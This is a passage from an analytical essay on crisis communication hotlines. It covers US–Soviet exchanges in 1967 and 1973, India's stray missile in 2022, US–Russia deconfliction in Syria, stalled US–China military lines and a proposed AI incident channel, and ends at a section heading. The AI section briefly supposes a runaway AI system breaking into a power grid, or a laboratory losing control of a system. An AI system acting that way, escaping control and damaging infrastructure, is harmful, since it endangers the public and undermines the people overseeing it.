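Historians disagree about this exchange. Miller sees it as a moment when the hotline intensified the crisis. Simon and Simon call the ultimatum reckless and credit the peaceful outcome mainly to calm judgment in Washington. But Kosygin would surely have delivered his threat without the hotline, and a slower channel would have left Johnson less time to tell him that the fighting was ending. The threat also gave Washington accurate, useful information about how much more Moscow cared about Syria than about Egypt.

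The speed of the exchange also had a drawback. On the same day, the Soviets sent a KGB officer, Boris Sedov, to lunch with Raymond Garthoff of the State Department to sound him out on how the Americans would respond to an intervention. The leaders had finished before the two men ate, so if the morning had gone badly, Kosygin would have made his decision without Sedov's report.

### 1973 and 2016

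Another Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, shows what happens when one side acts before explaining itself. On 23 October Leonid Brezhnev complained over the hotline that Israel was breaking a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had just arranged, and President Richard Nixon replied the same day that he would make sure Israel stopped. The next night Brezhnev used his embassy instead of the hotline. At about ten o'clock Dobrynin read Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, a letter in which Brezhnev proposed a joint force to police the ceasefire and said that if the United States would not take part, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone.

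Kissinger and his colleagues took Brezhnev's sentence as a threat to send troops. Around midnight they raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. Their written answer did not reach Dobrynin until shortly before six in the morning. Until then, the alert was the only reply, and Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose. According to later Soviet accounts, it puzzled and angered them because they had no firm plan to intervene. They chose not to match it, and the crisis passed within a day. Kissinger wanted the alert to alarm Moscow, so he may not have minded the delay. But it was a risky response to one sentence when a working hotline was available to ask Brezhnev what he meant.

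Washington was already fairly sure of Russian interference when it sent Moscow a warning on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. Earlier that month, the US government had publicly accused Russia of stealing e-mails and leaking them to interfere in the election. The White House sent the warning through the risk reduction centres, over the channel for cyber incidents that the two governments had added in 2013. The message warned against meddling with the election itself and stated that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. Press accounts described this as the channel's first use for a major incident and the Russian reply as noncommittal.

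American officials saw no attack on the voting on election day, though the leaks of stolen e-mails continued almost until the polls opened. It is unclear whether using the channel helped prevent an attack, because nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia had planned to disrupt the count, and President Barack Obama had already warned Vladimir Putin in person in September. The channel did allow the United States to send a written statement that Russia could not mistake for a rumour or for campaign talk.

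### A missile without an explanation

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile flew for about seven minutes, travelled more than 100 kilometres over Pakistani territory, and came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody.

No message could have arrived before the missile landed, because $T$ in the earlier formula would have had to be under seven minutes, hardly enough time for a commander to learn what his own crew had done. But after the impact, Pakistan's officers still had to judge whether something else was coming and whether to hit back. According to press reports, they were preparing a similar missile for a strike on India before they concluded that something was wrong with the one that had landed.

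When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan on 9 March 2022, India could have explained the launch over the telephone link between the two armies' heads of military operations, who later used it to agree to stop the fighting of May 2025. India reportedly did not use the link promptly. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March. The next day, India's defence ministry publicly blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the launch "deeply regrettable". In August, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

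India could have supplied all four parts of a good message, most of them within the hour. Its officers knew where the missile had come from and that it was unarmed, which Pakistan could confirm from the wreckage. They could also have said that no other missile was in the air, which Pakistan could confirm by radar. Pakistan later asked publicly why India had not informed it immediately, and India has never fully answered. Embarrassment probably played a part, and the time it took to report the mistake up the chain of command may have too. No rule required India to notify Pakistan, because the two countries' agreement on notifying missile tests covers only ballistic missiles.

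Pakistan's restraint depended a good deal on circumstances. A single missile that hit nothing of military value was unlikely to be the start of a war, and relations were fairly calm that spring. If the two countries' armies had been mobilised, India's two days of silence would have looked more threatening.

### Syria, where the telephone worked

The deconfliction line between American and Russian forces in Syria carried far more traffic than any hotline. Robert Hamilton, a US Army colonel who ran its cell for ground operations in 2017, describes it in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). Both sides were fighting ISIS, but Russia supported the Syrian government while the United States worked with the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a largely Kurdish-led militia.

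Hamilton got the job because of a threat made by telephone in mid-2017. The Russian commander called his American counterpart, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, at night and gave the Americans 48 hours to leave their base at al-Tanf or face attack. Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and said that if they were going to fight, he would hang up and tell the base to get ready. The Russian chose to talk. A young airman on night duty in Qatar had interpreted the call. Townsend then set up his own cell, with interpreters in the room, so that he could mute the telephone and ask them what a phrase really meant.

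In that call, the Americans used the line to correct the Russian commander's mistaken belief that they might leave if he pushed. In other calls, as the SDF advanced down the Euphrates that autumn, Russian officers would say that they had seen ISIS fighters in some area and were about to strike it. The Americans would reply that SDF and American troops were there and ask them to cancel, but the strikes usually went ahead, close enough to wound SDF soldiers. Hamilton thinks the Russians knew whom they were firing near and wanted to stop the advance. If he is right, there was no misreading for these calls to correct.

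On the night of 7 February 2018, several hundred pro-government fighters, including Russians from the private military company Wagner Group, attacked a Syrian Democratic Forces headquarters near Deir ez-Zor where American special forces were also present. American aircraft and artillery destroyed the force, killing up to 300 people by the highest estimates. It was the deadliest clash between Americans and Russians in decades, and it took place while the phone line between their militaries was working.

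Accounts differ on who warned whom. According to Small Wars Journal, American officials said at the time that they had been in contact with the Russians before, during and after the attack, and had told them the SDF was in the area. Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, said the Russians had told them they had no forces there. Hamilton, whose tour had ended by then, writes that the Americans warned the Russian headquarters they would defend the base, and that the Russian military disavowed the attack. War History Online's *The ‘first deadly clash’ between American and Russian citizens* adds that the Americans held their fire until they heard that no regular Russian troops were taking part.

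In *Securing the Signal*, Steins (2025) instead says that Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, they answered that they were staying, and Russia misread their resolve and attacked. This sounds very much like the al-Tanf call of 2017 followed by the 2018 battle, and Steins has probably conflated the two. The American version has earlier and more numerous witnesses, but nearly all of them are American, and the officials among them had reason to show that they had given fair warning.

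Even on the American account, the two sides misjudged each other badly. The attackers seem to have expected little resistance, or none from the air. The Americans asked the right question, whether Russia had troops there, but Russia's denial was true only in a narrow sense, since Wagner's men were Russians but not in the Russian armed forces. The denial made it easier for the Americans to open fire. It may also have kept the battle from growing, because Russia could not easily avenge troops it had denied having. Mattis called the attack "perplexing" and, weeks later, still could not explain it. PTV News' *Russia, US avoid second confrontation in Syria* reports that attempts to defuse the clash over the hotline had failed.

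Soon afterwards a similar group moved towards American positions. This time, according to Good Morning America, Mattis said that Russian instructions to the group had reduced the danger. The equipment was the same as in February, but Russian commanders were now willing to admit some influence over the men on the ground, and had seen what would happen to those men if they did not use it.

### Do lines prevent wars?

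*Call me, maybe?*, a review by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, is sceptical of the case for hotlines as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. It finds the reasoning behind hotlines clear but the empirical evidence that they work thin, and notes that nobody has ever tried to limit or end a nuclear war with one. It sees little value in adding new lines because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them, and it recommends better research first.

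Several historians view hotlines more favourably. Taylor and Bean (2022) survey the dispute in *Close Calls*. Haraldur Egilsson concluded that the hotline lived up to expectations in 1967 by clearing up misunderstandings, and Jeremi Suri credits hotlines with letting leaders talk in confidence, without posturing for the public. But Taylor and Bean point to users who evaded questions and made misleading claims, and to dangerous moments when nobody used the line at all. During the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, for example, Moscow did not ask Washington whether it had launched anything.

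The disagreement is hard to settle because the evidence is poor. Governments need not report when they use a line, and much of the praise comes from people who took part. Some of the best stories are also poorly sourced. In December 1984 a Soviet missile strayed over Norway and came down in Finland. The strategist Desmond Ball later listed this as a case in which Moscow had used the hotline to warn Washington, but he seems to have relied on a British tabloid. Even for 1967, where every message is available, no one can know how the week would have gone without the hotline. Soviet officers might not have been alarmed by the planes flying towards the *Liberty*.

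The cases support a narrower claim, that a line can carry a specific correction to the right person within an hour or so, and that an adversary will sometimes check it and act on it. This happened on 6 June 1967 and, more or less, on 8 June. No slower channel could have done this as quickly.

The objection that lines also carry threats is well supported. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Kissinger and an aide wrote to Moscow over the hotline to "keep up the pressure", as he put it in his memoirs. President Jimmy Carter said he had sent his toughest message over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But threats are often sincere, and a leader who misjudges his adversary's resolve needs to hear them. Townsend's blunt question at al-Tanf was also a threat, and it probably prevented a battle.

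Deception is the more serious worry. Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin's first message, on 5 June 1967, was a diversion meant to buy time for Moscow's Arab allies. He sent it six hours into the war, proposed nothing concrete, and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. They infer that the Politburo had approved a text drafted before the war. The inference is clever but not conclusive, since a committee working from confused battlefield reports could easily have written something just as vague.

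An attacker might also send a reassuring message during a nuclear strike to keep his victim waiting. Weighing messages by their likelihood ratio offers some protection. A receiver who gives a bare denial little weight loses almost nothing by reading it, provided he does not delay a decision merely because a message has arrived. If he delays for every denial, an attacker can easily stall him. Forged messages pose the same problem more severely.

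Miller accepts most of these objections but still regards a hotline as an insurance policy worth having. The comparison is fair on cost, since a line costs very little next to the forces whose use it might prevent. But a hotline depends on the adversary's willingness to answer and tell the truth when he trusts the caller least, and unlike an insurer, he has no contract obliging him to do so.

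## Getting the other side to answer

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two militaries had a working telephone link, which American officials had understood was meant for incidents like this one, but Wei would not take the call. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere", as Freeman and McFarland recount in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026).

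### Why a government lets the phone ring

Sometimes nobody on duty has permission to speak. Haenle (2021), a former White House director for China, calls this a key problem with the lines between Washington and Beijing in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system in which information moves down better than up. A junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence, so everyone waits for the leadership to decide what to say, which can take days. Meanwhile, the caller may suspect preparations for war when the leadership is still deliberating.

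A government may also stay silent on purpose. Chinese strategists have described crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power. Haenle reports that some Chinese scholars think military contact works against China's aims because it reduces the uncertainty that deters American forces.

Breaking off talks is also a convenient punishment. A government that does so loses little, makes the news, and can later present resuming the talks as a concession. China has often been willing to negotiate new lines soon after a crisis in which it ignored or cut the old ones. For example, talks on the 1998 presidential telephone line followed the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan.

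Habitual silence is a disadvantage for the silent side too. In the earlier example with invented numbers, hearing nothing raised the receiver's estimate of a deliberate attack from 20 to 33 per cent, because he expected a denial after an accident. If he has instead learned that this adversary stays silent 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 95 per cent after an attack, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and silence raises his estimate only to 21 per cent. He is less alarmed, but he has learned almost nothing, so he will decide from his sensors and existing suspicions.

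### Seatbelts for speeders

Beijing also objects to a hotline on principle. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and China wants them to leave. A hotline that keeps a collision from turning into a war makes those patrols safer for the United States, and so more attractive. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. Agreeing on rules for encounters also implies that the patrols are legitimate. In 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it kept adding forces in the region.

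A little arithmetic makes the argument stronger than it first sounds. The yearly risk of war from patrols is roughly

$$R = n \times p \times q$$

where $n$ is the number of patrols, $p$ is the chance that a patrol leads to a serious incident, and $q$ is the chance that an incident becomes a war. With invented figures of 1,000 patrols, one incident per thousand patrols and a 2 per cent chance of escalation, $R$ is 2 per cent a year. A good line might halve $q$ and bring $R$ down to 1 per cent. If the United States then felt safe enough to run 1,500 patrols, $R$ would be 1.5 per cent. War would still be less likely than before, but China would face 500 more patrols that it regards as spying. So China could reasonably refuse a line even if it believed that the line would prevent wars.

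Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't be as open as the United States because the two aren't militarily balanced the way Moscow and Washington were. The weaker side may need its rival to worry about what happens next. Chinese officials also say that crisis lines distract from what they see as the real cause of instability, Washington's failure to respect China's political system and core interests.

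The American reply is that China's silence has not reduced US patrols. Two US cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait in late August 2022, about three weeks after Beijing had cut off most military talks. If the patrols continue regardless, China has given up the protection that talks provide and gained nothing. Chinese crews also take risks. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. The Soviet Union also disliked American ships near its coasts, yet it signed an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea in 1972. By then, though, the Soviet navy was sailing close to other countries' coasts, which tends to support Hu's point about balance.

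The evidence seems to favor the American reply, though a few weeks of continued patrols can't show how many there would be if no line had ever existed. The reply is weakest on legitimacy, since rules for safe patrols do imply that patrols will go on. The Chinese argument is also an odd reason to ignore a call that is already ringing, because the patrol and the collision have already happened. Refusing to answer then makes sense only as a way to keep future patrols frightening, and it leaves China worse off in the current crisis.

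### From Hainan to the balloon

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 intelligence aircraft collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, as they had in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two accounts may describe different phone lines. Prueher was in the same city as the ministry he was calling, so better equipment would not have helped him.

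Years of negotiation produced the defence telephone link in 2008, and the two sides added video in 2015. According to Elmgren and Koh, ministers need 48 hours' notice to set up a call on it. In the earlier formula for the time to an answer, this adds two days to $t_{\text{ask}}$. In February 2023, following the procedure would have delayed a call to Wei Fenghe by two days even if he had been willing to take it.

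The link has worked at least once when it mattered. In the autumn of 2020 Chinese officials feared that President Trump would start a military confrontation before the election. The Pentagon first learned of this fear through unofficial contacts, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the link to tell his counterpart that no attack was coming. Haenle, who was on the National Security Council staff in 2009, says direct talks between the two militaries also helped to settle an incident that year in which Chinese fishing vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*. He adds that incidents resolved this way stay out of the headlines, so the public record makes the lines look less effective than they are. He is probably right, although nobody outside the two governments can say how many such incidents are missing from the record.

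When Beijing took the 2020 call, it feared an attack and wanted information. When it refused calls in 1999, 2001 and 2023, it was angry or embarrassed, and talking would mainly have helped the Americans explain themselves. China might therefore be more willing to answer in a nuclear alarm than over a balloon, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

Relations then got worse. In the first months of 2021 Austin tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission. Chinese media said he had broken protocol by not asking for the defence minister. In August 2022 US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and neither Austin nor Milley could reach his counterpart. China cancelled three series of military talks, including the meetings on safety at sea. It left the telephone link formally open, but this did not make the link more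 useful.

Talks resumed after President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023. Austin spoke to the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, the following April, one of several renewed contacts that Robertson (2024) notes in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. In November 2024 Dong refused to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that this was the first such breakdown in a year.

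Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, met Dong on 31 October 2025 and announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual, unlikely to have any practical effect, but lower-level officials did follow this one up. According to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), the American side requested a wider range of military contacts. By July 2026 the Pentagon official who had made the request, Alvaro Smith, was telling guests at the Chinese embassy that communication was "stronger than it has been in years". At the same event, as Robson reported in *Stars and Stripes*, Ambassador Xie Feng named four red lines that Washington should not challenge. One was Taiwan, the issue that had stopped the talks in 2022 and 2024.

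### The agreements of 2026

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks as saying that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. The summit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. China's one-page statement on the summit gave few details, according to the Associated Press.

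The US and Chinese militaries' crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A principal director from the Pentagon and a senior colonel led the delegations, both far below anyone who could order forces to stop. They discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Ten days later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson describing the meeting spoke of carrying out the presidents' consensus but did not mention a signature (Global Times, 2026). Tserkovny reported in mid-November that negotiators had hoped to finish before the leaders met again in Shenzhen.

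The two militaries do not appear to have signed the memorandum by early December. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month, where Trump and Xi expect to meet. All these promises come from a calm period. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that relations had kept "a stable and positive trajectory", according to China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A signature would show that Beijing wants good relations, which it has often shown before by negotiating. It would be much weaker evidence that anyone will answer during the next fight over Taiwan.

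The channel for AI incidents is newer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept the dispute over chip exports out of it. The leaders agreed to it within the week. In November Bessent described it as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, part of a wider dialogue meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

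Very little is public about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would report. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that these questions were still open, as were who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent returned from Shenzhen with an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but he gave no details of the channel.

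The missing definitions matter for nuclear risk because a runaway AI system that breaks into a power grid could look like the start of a war. Elmgren and Koh propose defining an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They would make alerts voluntary and limit them to technical facts. Under their plan, the State Department would run the American side with help from the government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry would work with the country's internet regulator.

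They would keep arguments about attribution off the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. This would protect the channel from quarrels, but when an attack happens, the victim often doesn't know whether a state is behind it. The channel would still be useful if one government could use it to say, "One of our laboratories has lost control of this system, and here is how to recognise it." The other side could check the technical details, so the message would be worth more than a bare denial. Pride may stop a government from sending such a message, as it probably did when India kept quiet about its stray missile in 2022.

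Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings alongside the alerts, to agree on definitions beforehand and review each incident afterwards. Its model is the 1998 maritime safety agreement, which has lasted because its scope is narrow and both sides find it useful. The model is imperfect, however, because the agreement's meetings were among those China cancelled in August 2022. A 2024 proposal in Lawfare was to agree explicitly to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. This would avoid negotiating a new line, but the telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which makes it unsuitable for an incident that spreads in minutes.

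### Two calls a day at Panmunjom

North Korea's leaders have repeatedly cut off and restored entire hotlines with South Korea. When the liaison line at the border village of Panmunjom is working, South Korean officials call at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and the two militaries make their own test calls. In June 2020 North Korea stopped answering all these calls, in anger at leaflets that activists had floated across the border, and a week later it blew up the joint liaison office. It began answering again in July 2021, stopped after two weeks because of South Korean exercises with the United States, resumed in October, and stopped again in April 2023.

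The North Koreans at the other end had answered the phone for months at a time until their superiors told them to stop, so lack of authority cannot explain the silence. Pyongyang used it as a public protest, and each time could then offer to start answering again. Beijing leaves the link open and declines particular calls, which is less dramatic but more flexible because it can still answer when it is frightened, as it did in 2020.

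In September 2020 North Korean soldiers shot dead a South Korean fisheries official found in their waters. The regular lines had been silent for three months, so Seoul had no quick way to ask about him. Yet three days after the killing, Seoul received an explanation and an apology from Kim Jong Un through a back channel, which showed that the North could communicate when it chose to.

North Korea also seems to read messages that it doesn't answer. In July 2025, South Korea wanted to send home six North Koreans whose boats had drifted south. It gave the time and place through the UN Command's separate line and got no reply, but North Korean vessels were waiting when the six crossed the sea boundary.

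### What might get an answer

That example is a good argument for text, because a written message arrives even when the other side refuses to pick up the phone. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text line between Washington and Beijing that would let the recipient confirm receipt without formally replying. This fits the Chinese problem well, because a duty officer could acknowledge a message without negotiating with a foreigner, and his superiors would have a written text to discuss. The receipt would not reveal China's intentions, but the sender would know that his explanation had arrived and would not need to repeat it by more alarming means.

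Governments could go further and authorise duty officers in advance to send a few set answers, such as "we are investigating" or "this launch was a test we announced on Tuesday". Leaders would approve the wording in peacetime, and the officer would only have to choose the answer that fits the facts he has. He would also need a rule for when he has no facts. Otherwise a frightened officer will pick the most reassuring answer, and the adversary will learn to ignore it.

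Agreed response times would reduce guesswork. The International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on disease outbreaks, require a government to answer or at least acknowledge a query from the World Health Organization within 24 hours. A nuclear line might need a receipt within five minutes and a first factual answer within thirty. A deadline gives a junior officer a reason to wake a general, and it lets both sides measure delays. But nobody can enforce it, and missing it in a crisis would itself cause alarm, so it is safer to set a modest deadline that staff can always meet. Nothing published about the AI channel mentions a deadline.

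Daily traffic has worked well between Washington and Moscow. Operators test the hotline every hour, and the risk reduction centres have kept exchanging launch notices through years of hostility. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges on an AI channel because routine use makes a call less unusual and keeps the staff in practice. But a government that wants to protest can stop a daily call more conspicuously than a yearly one, as happened with the Korean calls. Even so, because the calls were daily, Seoul knew immediately that the line was down.

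Keeping a line out of political disputes is the hardest remedy to carry out and the most valuable if it works. Elmgren and Koh favour civilian hosts because governments usually suspend military contacts first. But in August 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drugs, so civilian status offers only partial protection. Obscurity may help more, because a government has more reason to suspend a minister's telephone calls than contact between two little-known officials. From 1955 American and Chinese diplomats held regular talks although neither government recognised the other. The meetings were reportedly little more than shouting matches, but they continued until Kissinger's visit in 1971, and Freeman and McFarland credit them with lowering the risk of war at several moments. Bessent's decision to leave chip exports out of the AI proposal should help keep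 it out of political disputes, but his public speeches about the proposal draw attention to it.

Freeman and McFarland also recommend a non-political American coordinator who would stay on from one president to the next, and more unofficial meetings between retired officers and scholars. Such officers and scholars helped in 2020, but they cannot speak for their governments. Listeners can easily forget this, as the confusion over Scali and Feklisov in 1962 showed.

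These measures mostly help when the other side is willing to answer but slow, or when its officials are afraid to act without orders. They will not persuade a leader who has decided that silence serves him, but the caller can still send a full written explanation, point to facts the other side can check, and avoid reading too much into the lack of a reply.

### Spotting a failing line early

A missed test call is the clearest sign that the other side is refusing to answer, but it can have innocent causes. In June 2022 North Korea missed a morning call on the liaison line during heavy rain and was answering again the same day. In April 2023 calls on the liaison and military lines went unanswered at the same time. If each of two independent lines fails for technical reasons on one day in a hundred, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Silence on both lines is therefore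 much more likely to be deliberate than silence on one, unless the lines share a cable.

Other signs appear while the equipment still passes its tests. One side postpones meetings or sends more junior people. The two sides argue about protocol instead of setting a date for a call, as happened in 2021 over whom Austin should have asked to speak to. The line between the top NATO and Russian generals still passed its daily test in 2025, though the Russian general no longer responded.

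A government can look for this kind of failure by occasionally sending a harmless question that the duty officer has to take to a superior. It might ask the other side to confirm the impact area of an announced missile test, and record how long the answer takes, including at night and on public holidays. If answers that usually take forty minutes start to take a day, someone has changed the instructions at the other end. Learning this in a quiet month leaves time to complain and arrange another route.

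## Keeping a line working and believable in war

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other for four days, and then their heads of military operations arranged a ceasefire by telephone. This worked because the line was intact, both men were alive, and each believed he was talking to the other. In a nuclear war, or any war where each side attacks the other's communications, neither government could count on any of these conditions.

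Some of the most dangerous decisions come after fighting has started. Bunn (2026) writes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that American agencies in 2022 saw a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Bunn wants governments to work to reduce the risk at every step from peace to nuclear use, and asks how anyone can reassure an enemy amid hatred, fear and disinformation.

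### Agreeing on limits with an enemy

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a war stays limited only if both sides recognise the same limits, such as a river that troops do not cross or a weapon that nobody uses. But war makes these limits harder to negotiate and communicate. Schelling thought enemies often settle, without words, on limits so obvious that both can find them. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

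The most obvious limit in a war between nuclear powers is that nobody uses a nuclear weapon, and that limit is gone after the first nuclear explosion. A leader who has destroyed one ship with a nuclear weapon and means to stop there has to say so, because the enemy sees only a nuclear attack and may expect more. A ceasefire takes even more explanation. The two sides must agree on when it starts and which forces it covers, and they need a way to explain a missile that arrives an hour after the deadline from a submarine that never received the order.

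The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) quotes 1987 passages by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary. Carter pointed out that American strategy aimed to end a nuclear war before it became all-out, but that the hotline could work only if both sides spared each other's capitals. He added that if an attack was heavy enough to cut a government off from its own forces, reaching the enemy would be even harder.

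One could object that a line built to survive nuclear war makes a limited nuclear war look manageable, and so more tempting. This objection seems weaker than China's similar complaint that hotlines make American patrols safer. A leader considering a nuclear strike has much more to fear than poor communications, and if the war began by accident, the lack of a line would only make it harder to stop.

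### How a war cuts the line

The Washington–Moscow hotline has a cable and two satellite routes. An enemy can cut the cable, and a ship can break it by accident with a dragging anchor. An enemy can also jam a satellite's signal, break into its control system or destroy it. Bombing the ground station, which cannot move, may be easier still. The American station at Fort Detrick is only about 70 kilometres from the White House.

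A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can do damage over a much larger area. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths so that they give off a powerful radio pulse. This electromagnetic pulse drives sudden currents through wires, antennas and the electronics connected to them. It can reach every point on the ground with a direct line of sight to the explosion, out to a distance of

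$$d = R \arccos\left(\frac{R}{R+h}\right)$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and $h$ is the height of the burst. At 400 kilometres up, $d$ is about 2,200 kilometres. The United States set off a bomb at that height over the Pacific in July 1962. It put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left in space damaged several satellites. Nuclear explosions also disturb the upper atmosphere, which can weaken or block radio signals for hours. According to Steins, several countries now have non-nuclear pulse weapons too, although these work over much shorter distances.

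Cyber attacks can disable a line or let an enemy listen in. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) reports that many governments fear a sensitive message being intercepted more than it failing to arrive. A rumour that the line is insecure may therefore be enough to stop them using it. The paper also reports that some official systems are so old that senior leaders text each other on commercial apps instead. This is convenient in peacetime, but it depends on a phone network that may fail in the first hour of a war.

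The people at each end of a crisis line may be dead, in hiding or out of reach. On 11 September 2001, after the terrorist attacks, Russian President Vladimir Putin wanted to ask President George W. Bush why American forces were going on higher alert, but the White House could not connect him to Bush's aircraft. Putin did reach Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, who later recalled him saying that Russia was cancelling a military exercise.

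The attackers of 11 September 2001 were not trying to disrupt communications, yet the air defence command needed fourteen minutes to get a representative of the civil aviation authority onto an emergency call, and that person knew nothing about emergency procedures (Bracken 2020, *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*). President Bush's aircraft went to refuel at Barksdale air base in Louisiana, where crews had been loading live nuclear weapons onto bombers for an unrelated exercise. Bracken thinks Russian intelligence probably noticed the activity. If so, it could not have known that the president's arrival during the exercise was a coincidence.

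Adding more routes is the usual remedy, but it does little for the people. If each of $n$ routes survives with probability $r$, and the two ends survive with probabilities $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance of still having a working line is

$$P = s_A \, s_B \left[1-(1-r)^n\right]$$

If, to use invented figures, each route has a 50 per cent chance of surviving and each end has a 60 per cent chance, a line with three routes has a 32 per cent chance of working. Doubling the routes to six raises that only to 35 per cent. Keeping three routes and raising each end's chance of survival to 80 per cent, perhaps by moving the leader and giving him a portable terminal, raises it to 56 per cent.

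The formula also assumes that the routes fail independently. In November 1961 the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, lost all its links to the air defence command and the early-warning radars. Its officers wondered whether they were under attack, and crews got ready to take off. The supposedly separate links all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

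### When silence looks like the first blow

SAC's officers had good reason to suspect an attack. Bracken writes that many of their war games opened with a Soviet nuclear strike on Washington and high-altitude explosions over Nebraska, home of SAC's headquarters, to knock out the power and telephone networks. An attacker who silenced American commanders first could expect a weaker, less coordinated retaliation. Officers who had played these games would probably have remembered them when their screens went blank.

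Bracken distinguishes attacks meant to disrupt an enemy's communications from attacks on other targets that disrupt them as a side effect. A general might bomb a telephone exchange to silence an army, or bomb an airfield without realising that the hotline's cable runs beneath it. Bracken wants military planners to treat the second kind much as they treat civilian casualties, by estimating the damage beforehand and asking whether the target is worth it. He worries that civilian leaders may approve a "conventional" attack without knowing that the enemy's conventional and nuclear forces share warning and communications systems.

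The distinction between deliberate and accidental attacks is useful to the attacker, but the victim cannot tell which has happened. Both leave him with a dead line and no easy way to ask about it, and he may take either for an attempt to paralyse him before a nuclear strike. Jamming is somewhat less dangerous than bombing, since the jammer can stop when he wants to talk.

A dead line is more alarming if lines are rarely cut in conventional war. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear strike is coming, and that an enemy preparing one would cut his communications first 80 per cent of the time. If enemies fighting a conventional war cut them 5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 16, and losing the line raises his estimate to 46 per cent. If they do so 40 per cent of the time, the ratio is 2 and his estimate rises only to about 10 per cent. A government that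 normally spares its adversary's communications therefore makes any loss that does occur more alarming. This seems an acceptable drawback, because losses become rarer and the adversary can still ask questions.

### Who is really speaking

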